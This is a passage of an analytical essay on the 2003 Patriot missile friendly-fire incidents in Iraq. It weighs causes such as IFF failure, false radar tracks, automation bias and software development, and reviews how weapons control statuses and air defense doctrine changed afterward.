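The fullest account is Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*. Lambeth describes allied pilots who, when a Patriot radar locked onto them, maneuvered hard, released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) and called the AWACS control aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. According to the Air Force, the F-16 pilot did not know that the radar belonged to a Patriot. Another F-16 pilot complained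 that the batteries had been locking onto aircraft regularly and noted that there was now one fewer radar to do it.

The public accounts do not establish how Patriot had classified the F-16, whether the aircraft answered IFF, or which status and mode the battery was using. A military spokesman told the Associated Press at the time that it was not clear whether an IFF failure had played a part. It is also unclear whether the battery and the pilot could have contacted each other before the pilot fired.

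A battery has to track an aircraft to identify it, and it can do so under weapons hold as well as weapons free, so a radar lock does not show that the crew is about to fire. But the F-16 pilot could not know the battery's status, and from the cockpit, a battery that was only tracking the aircraft could look much like one preparing to shoot.

The battery's status also placed no limit on the pilot, because weapons control statuses govern the use of weapons against targets in the air and the F-16 was attacking a radar on the ground. The pilot's own rules of engagement applied, including the right of self-defense. The American pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the Patriot battery. The available accounts suggest a mistake much like the one over Kuwait two days earlier, when a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado because they thought it was an anti-radiation missile. In both cases, one friendly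 force apparently took another for a threat and fired first.

CNAS describes the radar as destroyed, while NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes it as damaged. That site rewrites news stories, so its wording deserves less weight. *Army of None* counts the incident as a third case of fratricide, although nobody died.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18C fighter back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk alongside another F/A-18. He was 30 and belonged to Strike Fighter Squadron 195, according to Military Times' *Navy Lt. Nathan D. White*. He had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

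The aircraft were near Karbala, about 80 kilometers from Baghdad. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, another page that users can edit, puts the loss at 12:45 a.m. local time on April 3. Official accounts give April 2, presumably because they use Greenwich time. An early report, CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, said White was on a bombing run, but Central Command's later summary said both aircraft were returning to the ship.

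The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes that summary. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's control center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected what it took to be a missile aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others seem more reliable, and the operators grew more confident that they were all seeing the same missile.

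Two interceptors were soon in the air. White saw them and tried to evade, but both hit his aircraft, according to *Army of None*, and he was killed. The pilot of the other F/A-18 returned safely to the carrier.

Communications were much better than in the Tornado case. The two batteries and the battalion were exchanging reports, and an officer above the battery gave the decisive order. But their shared picture was wrong, so the extra reports reinforced the mistake.

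### A misread airplane or a false track

Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley likewise wrote in 2007 that the F/A-18 had been misclassified as a ballistic missile. But a decade later, in *Patriot Wars*, he wrote that the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars, so there was nothing at the position shown on the screen.

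In this version, the interceptors flew toward an empty point in the sky. They were PAC-3 missiles, which use their own small radars to steer into the target at the end of their flight. When those radars switched on to search for the ballistic missile, they detected White's aircraft nearby.

*Army of None* gives the same explanation and adds a possible reason for the interference. Patriot units normally spread out to cover an area, but these were strung out along the main highway to Baghdad behind the advancing army, so their radars may have overlapped. Scharre also writes that White's IFF was working and that Patriot correctly displayed his plane as an aircraft.

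The false track is the more likely explanation. A typical ballistic missile near the end of its flight is several times faster than a fighter, and Central Command never explained how three groups of operators had confused the two. A false track is also consistent with White's transponder having worked, because there would have been no aircraft at the track's position to send an IFF reply. If the software had misread White's own track, a valid reply would have been strong evidence against the shot. Interference between neighboring radars could also explain why two batteries reported the same missile.

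The evidence has weaknesses. Scharre relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, so their accounts are not independent, although CNAS also cites a 2005 magazine article for the interference. The explanation also requires that White happened to be near the false missile's apparent position. Scharre writes that Army investigators still did not know for certain why the interceptors hit White.

### An order to get ready

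The batteries had their launchers on standby, a precaution commanders had adopted after the Tornado was lost. When the missile warning came, the battalion's tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer fired as soon as a launcher became available.

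Hawley suggests that the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. *Army of None* describes the same sequence and adds that the unit was in manual mode for anti-radiation missiles. (By "manual" Scharre means that a person must command the shot, as in semi-automatic mode.)

Other accounts describe the launch differently. The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered two missiles launched. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the US Navy, in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. If either account is right, someone knowingly ordered the shot.

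The wording of Central Command's summary may explain the disagreement. According to the summary, as quoted by NBC News Clone, the center ordered the targeted battery "to launch status", two interceptors were then launched, and this violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status. A journalist could reasonably read an order to "launch status" as an order to launch, but the phrase also closely matches Hawley's account of an order to make the launchers ready. The quotation supports Hawley's version but doesn't prove it, because it comes from a rewritten news story.

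The computer probably launched the missiles in automatic mode after a person removed the last barrier to launch without intending to fire. Hawley, whose team studied the inquiry documents, gives the most detailed account and explains why an order to prepare led directly to a launch.

The override time, the delay before an automatic launch, may not have given anyone a chance to intervene. In the 1987 software, this delay began when a track entered the computer's queue. If the 2003 software worked the same way and the false missile was already in the queue while the launchers were on standby, some or all of the delay could have passed before the order was given.

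A battery that launched automatically was probably not under weapons hold, assuming later software kept the 1987 rule against automatic engagements under that status. Whether it was under weapons tight or weapons free makes little difference, since a target taken for a ballistic missile could be engaged under either.

There was also a dispute over whether someone should have stopped the interceptors in flight. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there was enough evidence after launch to end the engagement. Hawley thought this was hindsight. NBC News Clone recounts that Navy officials told White's father the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after White saw them launch, which would have left the tactical director less than ten seconds to recognize the mistake and get the missiles destroyed. A Central Command spokeswoman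 told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The three incidents compared

| | RAF Tornado | US Air Force F-16 | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time | March 22, 11:48 p.m. Greenwich time (2:48 a.m. on March 23 in Kuwait) | March 24; time not established | April 2 in official accounts; 12:45 a.m. on April 3 local time in a user-edited source |
| Place | Kuwait, near Ali Al Salem Air Base | Near Najaf, Iraq | Near Karbala, Iraq |
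| What Patriot's radar showed | The Tornado, classified as an anti-radiation missile | The F-16; classification not public | A ballistic missile, probably a false track |
| IFF | No reply; the aircraft's IFF had probably lost power, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Not established | Reportedly working |
| Communications | Radio relay through a neighboring battery | Not established | Two batteries in contact with their battalion |
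| Weapons control status | Not public; self-defense allowed the shot under any status | Not public; did not govern the pilot's shot | Not public; probably weapons tight or free for ballistic missiles |
| Patriot engagement mode | Probably semi-automatic for anti-radiation missiles | Not public | Automatic for ballistic missiles |
| Who or what fired | The Patriot crew | The F-16 pilot, at the Patriot radar | Probably the computer, after an order to make the launchers ready |
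| Casualties | Two killed | None | One killed |

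## What caused the 2003 shootdowns, and whether a stricter status would have prevented them

Investigators have blamed the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18 on failed identification equipment, poor communications, overly trusting crews and badly designed software. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different remedies. They also help show whether a stricter weapons control status would have saved the two aircraft.

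### Failed identification and missing information

The broadest public review came from a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005). Between August 2003 and June 2004, its members heard briefings from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command, the National Security Agency and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The full report is secret. In a short public summary, the Board warns that there is often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identifies shortfalls in Mode 4 identification, the sharing of the air picture, and the way Patriot's crews and software worked.

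Mode 4 had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Board recommended fixing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors as extra protection. Mode 4 failure explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one, since the British inquiry concluded that a valid reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shot, while the F/A-18's transponder was reportedly working.

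The Board also found that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships could not routinely exchange tracks or work out which tracks referred to the same object. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone", with its battalion as its closest connection. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper from September 2003, adds that Patriot units across the theater did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw.

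The Tornado battery is a clear example of this isolation. The units in the F/A-18 case were in contact but shared a mistake, so they probably needed evidence from a different kind of sensor more than better links to each other.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for the decisions behind the Tornado battery's isolation. McCarthy used the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the conditions needed to prevent an accident, such as "friendly aircraft must be properly identified as friendly", then works upward from the equipment to the top headquarters, asking at each level who should have enforced those conditions and why they didn't.

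McCarthy found gaps at every level:

- The ground crew checked only Mode 4 before takeoff, and apparently nobody noticed during the mission that the Tornado was not answering.
- The Patriot battalion let a battery without a data link or Mode 1 codes keep operating.
- The air command wrote approach procedures that ignored the batteries' positions.
- The land and air commands had liaison officers with each other but still failed to coordinate.

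The thesis recommends testing every IFF mode before takeoff and again whenever a new controller takes over the flight. It also recommends limiting Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles to the types expected in the theater, and reconsidering whether isolated batteries should operate where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats.

McCarthy relied on the British and Defense Science Board summaries, so the thesis adds analysis but little new evidence. Analysts using its method look for a failure at every level, so they tend to find one, and the method doesn't rank the failures by importance. Still, the thesis shows that several organizations could have prevented the accident before the battery crew had to decide.

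### Crews who trusted the software

The Board also criticized Patriot's operating protocol for being "largely automatic" and the Army for training crews to trust the software. It considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied this problem in more detail. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than get another reconstruction of each shot. During the summer and fall of 2004, the team read documents from the official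 inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

Hawley traces the problem to engineers who automated Patriot without working out which tasks this left to the crew, or whether people could do them. Operational tests later showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 strengthened trust in the system. Training consisted largely of "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley argues that by 2003 crews were prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies.

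Automation also makes vigilance harder. In Hawley's account, operators who mostly watch a computer have more indicators to monitor but little to do from moment to moment. They lose familiarity with the system and take longer to understand an unusual situation. A long run of correct outputs from the computer makes them less likely to check the next one. Hawley therefore doubts that telling crews to be more alert will achieve much.

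The laboratory's two main recommendations were that the Army redesign crew roles and command arrangements so that soldiers really make the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. Hawley wants training to include difficult, ambiguous cases in which the computer may be wrong, because a crew can be very good at routine drills and still not know when to distrust the computer.

Other evidence supports parts of this account. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and carried out simulated engagements of friendly forces in another exercise in April 2002. According to the Army information paper, units knew little about the settings they loaded into Patriot or how these affected the air battle. Hawley also reports that similar errors were still common in a later test of upgraded software.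 Because the crews in that test had been poorly prepared, it doesn't show whether the errors came from bad software or bad training.

Hawley had warned about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. This could be a successful prediction, or a reason to suspect that he found what he expected to find. The exercises support the first reading, since they took place before the war and had nothing to do with him.

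It is less certain that better crews would have decided differently. Hawley writes that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the Ministry of Defence says about a minute. The British figure is better supported because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, though Hawley may have been counting only part of the engagement. Even in a minute, a crew that doubted the classification would have had little evidence to check it against. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the crew's radar.

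Giving people more control does not guarantee a better decision either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, contrasts the Army's reliance on Patriot's automation with the Navy's preference for human judgment on Aegis ships. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

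### Software development and false targets

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the root cause of the shootdowns was the way the military buys software. The Army and Raytheon developed Patriot in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, testing and use. Operators gave most of their feedback near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. The article recommends involving operators earlier and revising the software repeatedly.

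This helps explain why known problems persisted until 2003. But the article relies heavily on Hawley for its account of Patriot, so it is only partly independent of his study. It also attributes the poor IFF performance to technology that Raytheon developed, whereas the Board's public summary criticizes Mode 4 as a whole without singling out the company. In the Tornado case, the most likely fault was a power failure aboard a British aircraft.

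Radar interference is a more specific explanation. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that two similar radars tracking the same airplane could create a "ghost" missile. Each radar calculates distance from the time its own pulse takes to return. If it picks up a neighboring radar's pulse instead, the calculated distance is wrong, and the computer may place a target where there is nothing.

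Other accounts make this plausible. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described false missile tracks in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). He said some corresponded to nothing and others were friendly aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, an Army history lists electronic interference as a possible factor in the F/A-18 shootdown.

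Postol extended the explanation to both shootdowns in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Applying it to the Tornado is hard to reconcile with the British finding that the aircraft's own descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The table compares how well each explanation fits the two cases.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| IFF failure | Strong fit: the battery received no reply | Poor fit: the transponder was reportedly working |
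| Poor sharing of the air picture | Strong fit: the battery had no data link | Partial fit: the units shared a false picture |
| Too much trust in automation | Strong fit: the crew accepted the classification | Strong fit: the units accepted the track, and an order to prepare probably caused a launch |
| Radar interference | No good evidence | Strong fit, but not proved |

Trust in automation is the only explanation that fits both shootdowns well, but it is also the broadest, and it doesn't explain why a false missile appeared on the screen. The missing IFF reply and the broad missile criteria explain that in the Tornado's case, and interference probably explains it in the other.

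### Why rare errors led to shootdowns

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. That is roughly 4,600 flights per engagement, which the Board gives as a ratio of 4,000 to 1. The ratio compares flights with missile engagements, although McCarthy calls it the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

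With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can produce shootdowns. If aircraft failed to identify themselves to a battery on 1 percent of the 41,000 flights, that would be 410 flights. If the software mistook one in 200 of those aircraft for a missile, and crews fired every time, they would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. These rates are invented, and chosen to give a result close to what happened.

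The combined error rate in this example is one in 20,000 flights, so the system handles 99.995 percent of them correctly. If *N* is the number of friendly flights, *r* the error rate and *M* the number of real missiles engaged, the share of engagements directed at friendly aircraft is

*Nr* / (*Nr* + *M*).

With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, friendly aircraft made up about 19 percent of Patriot's engagements. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the share would have been about 0.2 percent, with the same software and the same two friendly aircraft lost. A system built for mass missile attacks can therefore look very reliable during one but dangerous in a war with few missiles.

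A slightly lower error rate would not have removed the danger. If errors are independent, an average of two shootdowns per war means an 87 percent chance of at least one. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would require an error rate of about one in 390,000 flights, nearly 20 times lower than the assumed rate.

The Board makes a similar point by estimating the number of possible observations. If each of about 60 Patriot units had seen each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and a one-in-a-million error would be expected two or three times. Most units could not have seen most flights, but a unit could observe the same aircraft many times.

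The calculation fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, which the software may not have misidentified. If interference created a false missile track, the relevant rate is how often such tracks appeared, and no public source gives it. Heavy friendly traffic still mattered, because it made an interceptor launched at a nonexistent missile more likely to find an airplane nearby.

Hawley's figure of 18 percent is the share of engagements by US Patriot units that involved friendly aircraft, two of eleven. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three in twelve, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. A pilot's chance of being shot down was much lower, about one in 20,500 per flight. Two events are also too few for a precise estimate. Treating the eleven engagements as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent.

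### The argument for a stricter status

Critics called for tighter rules within weeks of the shootdowns. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot could not tell missiles from airplanes, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, said commanders should have stopped using it until they understood the problem.

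The narrower claim that a stricter weapons control status would have saved the aircraft depends on four premises:

1. The status in force was loose enough to tighten.
2. That status governed the two shots.
3. Under a stricter status, nobody would have fired.
4. Patriot could still have stopped enough real missiles.

A stricter status for aircraft may have made little difference. The Defense Science Board states that Patriot had no assigned air defense role in the war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The actual status is not public, but weapons hold against aircraft would mostly have repeated an existing restriction. Coyle asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, but the crews did not believe they were.

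That is also why a status for aircraft did not govern either shot. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defense, so even weapons hold against every kind of target would not have stopped them, and the argument's second premise is false in that case.

Weapons tight would not have prevented the shot at the F/A-18, which was mistaken for a ballistic missile, but weapons hold might have. If the 2003 software still followed the 1987 rule against automatic engagements under weapons hold, making the launchers ready would not have caused a launch, and someone would have had to order the shot.

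That person might well have ordered it, since all the units involved believed a missile was coming. The battery that thought it was under attack could also have fired in self-defense. A delay could have saved the pilot if the false track had disappeared or the F/A-18 had flown farther from it, but the public accounts don't give the track's duration. A stricter status might have prevented this shootdown, but only by restricting Patriot's main task.

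### Holding the launchers back

A better version of the argument is that commanders should have kept the launchers from firing until someone ordered a particular shot. Unlike a weapons control status, this restriction could also cover self-defense, so that the crew would have needed an order even when the computer showed a missile heading for them.

Asking for permission through the neighboring battery's radio would have taken up part of the available minute, and the Tornado might have stopped looking like a missile in that time. The delay could have saved the aircraft even if nobody at headquarters had recognized the mistake.

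After losing the Tornado, commanders ordered launchers to standby. That was a weaker version of this check, because it left batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Combining standby with semi-automatic mode would have fixed this fault, because a ready launcher would still have needed a separate command to fire. The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* reports that commanders barred fully automatic launcher settings after the second shootdown.

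According to Hawley, the Air Force also barred Patriot units from engaging anything without specific permission, even in self-defense. This was stricter than weapons hold. Had the rule applied on March 22, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have fired without permission. Hawley writes that the rule effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot units launched nothing more during the war, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to engage, so nobody learned whether permission would have come in time.

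An extra check also depends on people using it. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea, according to Janes. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. During that time, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

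### The cost against short-range missiles

Requiring an order for every shot would have been most dangerous against Iraq's FROG-7, a short-range rocket. The Arms Control Association reports that Patriot crews had to detect and engage it within roughly 90 seconds. If detection and classification took 20 seconds, 70 would remain. If the battalion then answered a request to fire in 20 seconds, the battery would have 50 left, but if a distant air commander took a minute to answer, it would have only 10. If two rockets arrived together and that commander handled one request at a time, the second answer would come too late.

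The Army history instead suggested considering more senior officers for command of Patriot batteries. This would keep the decision close to the launchers and give it to someone with more experience, but that person would not have a better air picture.

One can compare the possible costs in lives. The two shootdowns killed three people, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose a delay raises the chance that each missile gets through by *p*, and each missile that gets through kills *L* people on average. The delay then costs more lives than it saves if

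9*pL* > 3.

In 1991, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If every missile that got through killed that many people, a rise of just over 1 percentage point in the chance of a miss would cancel the benefit. It would take a rise of more than 33 percentage points if each missile killed one person on average.

Dhahran was an unusually bad case. In 2003, Patriot units did not engage 14 of at least 23 missiles that Iraq fired, and the Defense Science Board says the ballistic missiles killed nobody in the coalition forces. But some of the 14 were probably heading for empty ground, so they may not be a good guide to what the nine that Patriot engaged would have done if left alone. Commanders also feared chemical warheads and could not have known beforehand how little harm the missiles would do.

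Delaying a shot was probably less dangerous against anti-radiation missiles than against ballistic missiles. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery's radar and the soldiers near it, whereas a ballistic missile can hit a crowded barracks. The only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot radar during the invasion came from the American F-16, and it hurt nobody. One lucky outcome doesn't prove that waiting was safe. Still, commanders had a better case for requiring a second check before self-defense shots like the one that killed the Tornado's crew than for slowing every shot at a ballistic missile.

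## What Army and joint doctrine changed after 2003

The current definitions of weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free differ only slightly from those the Army used long before 2003. The rules around them changed more, including who may identify a track and which Army officer sits beside the air commander. Few of these changes have a documented link to the shootdowns. The clearest responses were wartime orders, which did not become general doctrine.

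### The wording before the war

The U.S. Army's *Dictionary of United States Army Terms* (1983) defines a weapons control status as a limit on how freely the Army's air defense units may fire in a combat zone. The entry names the three statuses but does not define them, probably because the Army had stopped repeating terms that were already in the Defense Department's joint dictionary.

Other Army definitions from the Cold War are much like today's. Under weapons free, crews could fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, they could fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile under the criteria in force. Under weapons hold, they could fire only in self-defense. The definitions also covered aircraft of doubtful identity, which crews could engage under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

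When the war began, the Army's general guide to its air defense weapons was the *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2000), which had replaced a 1984 edition. Its glossary includes "weapon control status" only to explain an abbreviation. Its chapter on threats describes a shift from airplanes and helicopters toward ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, drones and rockets, partly because an enemy could buy many drones or cruise missiles for the price of one or two advanced aircraft. That expectation was a reason to favor fast, automated engagement.

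In its 1987 Patriot manual, the Army preferred automatic mode in general, and in its 1997 manual it told crews to use that mode against ballistic missiles. The list *Army Field Manuals* dates a newer manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, to May 13, 2002, ten months before the invasion of Iraq, so any faults in Patriot doctrine in 2003 were not due to its age.

### The emergency orders of spring 2003

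Commanders placed three restrictions on Patriot during the war. Hawley reports a standby order and a permission rule, and The National Interest reports a bar on automatic settings. The public accounts do not reproduce the orders themselves.

| Restriction | When it began | What it prevented | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | After the Tornado shootdown | Any launch until someone made a launcher ready | Automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer could fire once a launcher was ready |
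| No fully automatic launcher settings | After the F/A-18 shootdown | A launch by the computer alone | Shots that a crew member commanded |
| No engagement without specific permission | Probably after the F/A-18 shootdown | Any shot on the crew's own judgment, even in self-defense | Shots that higher command approved one by one |

The permission rule applied only to people, so the ban on automatic settings was still needed. A Patriot computer in automatic mode fires without permission from a distant headquarters. To make the rule work, commanders also had to take the computer out of automatic mode or keep the launchers on standby.

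The standby order was still in force when the F/A-18 was hit, just under eleven days after the Tornado. The accounts give no end date for any of the three restrictions and do not specify whether the ban on automatic settings covered every Patriot unit in the theater and every type of target.

None of the restrictions became a general rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 doctrine and the U.S. Army's 2020 manual still let units fire in self-defense without permission, and the Army manual still provides for systems "operating in the automatic mode". Manuals set only the general pattern, so a theater commander could have kept stricter local orders in force for years.

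Dropping the restrictions was defensible, because orders that suited a war with few missiles could be disastrous in a war that began with a hundred missiles. But doctrine could have described the restrictions as an option for wars like the one in Iraq. The Army's 2020 rules of engagement do not mention them.

### How the five rules compare

The table compares Army wording from the 1980s and 1990s with the wording in the 2017 joint manual and the 2020 Army manual. Some of the changes may have come before the war.

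| Rule | Earlier Army wording | Wording in 2017 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Free: anything not positively identified as friendly. Tight: only what is positively identified as hostile. Hold: only self-defense. | Free: the same in substance. Tight: only what is identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Hold: self-defense, or an order from proper higher authority. |
| Normal status | None singled out | Weapons tight |
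| Who sets the status | A commander, for the unit's own air defense weapons | The area air defense commander or a delegated subordinate, for fighters and ground weapons |
| Automatic mode | Preferred in 1987; for use against ballistic missiles in 1997 | No stated preference in the Army's rules of engagement |
| Lost communications | Circumstances "may force autonomous operations" | Autonomous operations begin once voice, data link and chat have all failed |

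The definition of weapons tight no longer includes the word "positively". Read strictly, the older wording required direct evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The newer wording allows any evidence that the rules of engagement allow, which can include a breach of procedure such as leaving a corridor. The practical difference may be small, because the older definition also referred to the hostile criteria in force, which could be just as broad.

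The newer definition of weapons hold also permits firing when a higher authority orders it. This change probably made an existing practice explicit, since a commander who imposes a restriction can normally make exceptions to it.

Calling weapons tight the normal status gives commanders a default, so somebody has to justify choosing weapons free, at least informally. The older definitions described both weapons free and weapons tight as normal in the combat zone, which left commanders without a default.

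The change in who sets the status matters more. Under the older definition, a commander uses the status to control the unit's own weapons. Under the newer one, a single officer sets the statuses for a whole theater, and they apply to fighter pilots as well as missile crews. According to the U.S. Army, the written plans for air defense and airspace control may state the status and who holds identification and engagement authority. A battery can then look up what it may shoot at and whom it must ask.

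None of these changes addresses what went wrong in 2003. Every version of weapons hold allows a shot in self-defense, like the one at the Tornado. In 2020 the U.S. Army still generally treated ballistic missiles as hostile because of their flight path, so the new wording of weapons tight does no more than the old to prevent a shot at a false missile track like the one in the F/A-18 case.

### What the lists of changes show

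The Joint Chiefs of Staff list 13 changes between the March 2012 and April 2017 editions of the joint manual. Among other things, the 2017 edition puts the discussion of identification in one place, extends the definitions of missile and joint engagement zones to cover ballistic missiles, and adds material on drones and cyberspace. The list does not single out the control statuses, although its last item covers modified terms in general.

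For its 2020 edition, the U.S. Army lists "weapons control status" among the modified terms and notes that it adopted the joint definition of "weapons free". The list does not include weapons hold or weapons tight. The Army was probably aligning its terms with the joint manual, which takes precedence when the two conflict. Nothing in the list connects the changes to fratricide.

The Joint Chiefs kept "recognized" in their definition of a weapons free zone after switching to "identified" elsewhere, which also suggests gradual editing. Someone rethinking the statuses after an accident would probably have changed the word in both places.

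The Army's list also contains 24 new terms, but many of the ideas are old. One of the terms is "engage hold", an order Patriot crews could already give in the 1987 software. Another is "alert state", but the Army already had commanders set a "required state of alert" for each unit in 1983, and its *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Operations* (2000) covers alert statuses. The Army explains that some of the terms had appeared repeatedly in its manuals without a definition.

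The Army's main air defense manual first formally defined "classification" 17 years after a wrong classification led to the Tornado shootdown. A shared definition helps crews and engineers discuss such errors, but it doesn't make the software better at avoiding them.

Other terms changed more than the statuses did. In 2000 the U.S. Army defined rules of engagement as directives on when weapons may fire at an aerial threat. The joint definition in the Army's 2020 manual also covers the limits on fighting and the decision to continue an engagement. That wording applies to the dispute over whether someone should have destroyed the interceptors chasing the F/A-18, though there is no sign that the dispute prompted it.

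The U.S. Army also changed its orders for single engagements. In 1983 it called them "special control instructions" and gave hold fire, cease fire and cease engagement as examples. By 2020 its list also included engage, cover and engage hold, and it treated cease fire and cease engagement as the same order, which gives crews one less distinction to remember.

The definition of positive control did not change in the decade after the 2003 war. The U.S. Army wrote in 2000 that positive control relies on the "identification, tracking, and direction of aircraft", and the joint airspace manual of 2014 has the same three elements. The Army did not replace "direction" with "detection" until 2020, so that change was not a response to the war.

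### The fire control officer and the authority to identify

The 2007 edition of the joint manual added material on two subjects closer to the causes of the shootdowns: the authority to identify a track and approve an engagement, and the air defense artillery fire control officer. By 2017, Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine had a separate heading for identification, commit and engagement authorities.

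Separating the authority to label a track from the authority to approve a shot makes it easier to see who should have caught a mistake. The headquarters approving the shot can ask what evidence supports the label. Separation helps only when that headquarters has time to ask and some evidence of its own. In the F/A-18 case, several units looked at the same false missile track, and each made the others more confident that it was real.

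The services knew before the 2003 war that their air and missile units had to communicate with each other. The fire control officer had a predecessor in the "air defense artillery controller", which the U.S. Army listed in 1983. This officer worked at the sector control center and told the Army's air defense commander what was happening there. In 1993 several services published joint procedures for AWACS aircraft and ground-based air defenses, according to the bibliography of the U.S. Army's 2000 handbook. The list *Army Field Manuals* includes a January 2001 manual on coordination between the joint air operations center and the Army's air and missile defense command.

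The later manuals gave the officer a larger and clearer job. The 2000 handbook has no section on the fire control officer, but the U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2007) does. In 2020 the U.S. Army described a team of three: the officer, a control assistant and an operations assistant. The team must sit with the commander who holds engagement authority, and the Army calls it essential that the officer have:

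- a display of the host's combined air picture
- voice and data links to the Army battalions and separate batteries below
- direct access to the host's senior weapons officer, for instance the senior director aboard an AWACS

The 1983 controller mainly reported to an Army commander. The modern officer also relays the air commander's orders to Army units and helps the air commander protect friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army also tasks the officer with enabling rapid engagements. This can conflict with protecting friendly aircraft, because the checks that protect them take time.

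A fire control officer could have helped the Tornado most by acting early. Suppose an AWACS crew notices that a returning strike aircraft isn't answering IFF and tells the officer, who calls the battalion, which calls a neighboring battery, which radios the isolated one. If the first step takes 20 seconds and each later one takes 10, the warning arrives after 50 seconds. A battery crew with one minute to decide would have 10 seconds left. If the AWACS crew notices the problem five minutes before the aircraft starts to descend, the same calls reach the battery with plenty of time to spare.

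The officer's position is less useful against ballistic missiles. The Army usually leaves decisions about those to the battalion or a lower unit, so a crew may not need approval to fire from the commander the officer sits beside. Both Patriot crews in 2003 thought they were shooting at missiles. The expanded role therefore helps crews deal with aircraft that appear on the screen as aircraft, but it helps with aircraft misclassified as missiles mainly if the officer has already passed on what the air command knows.

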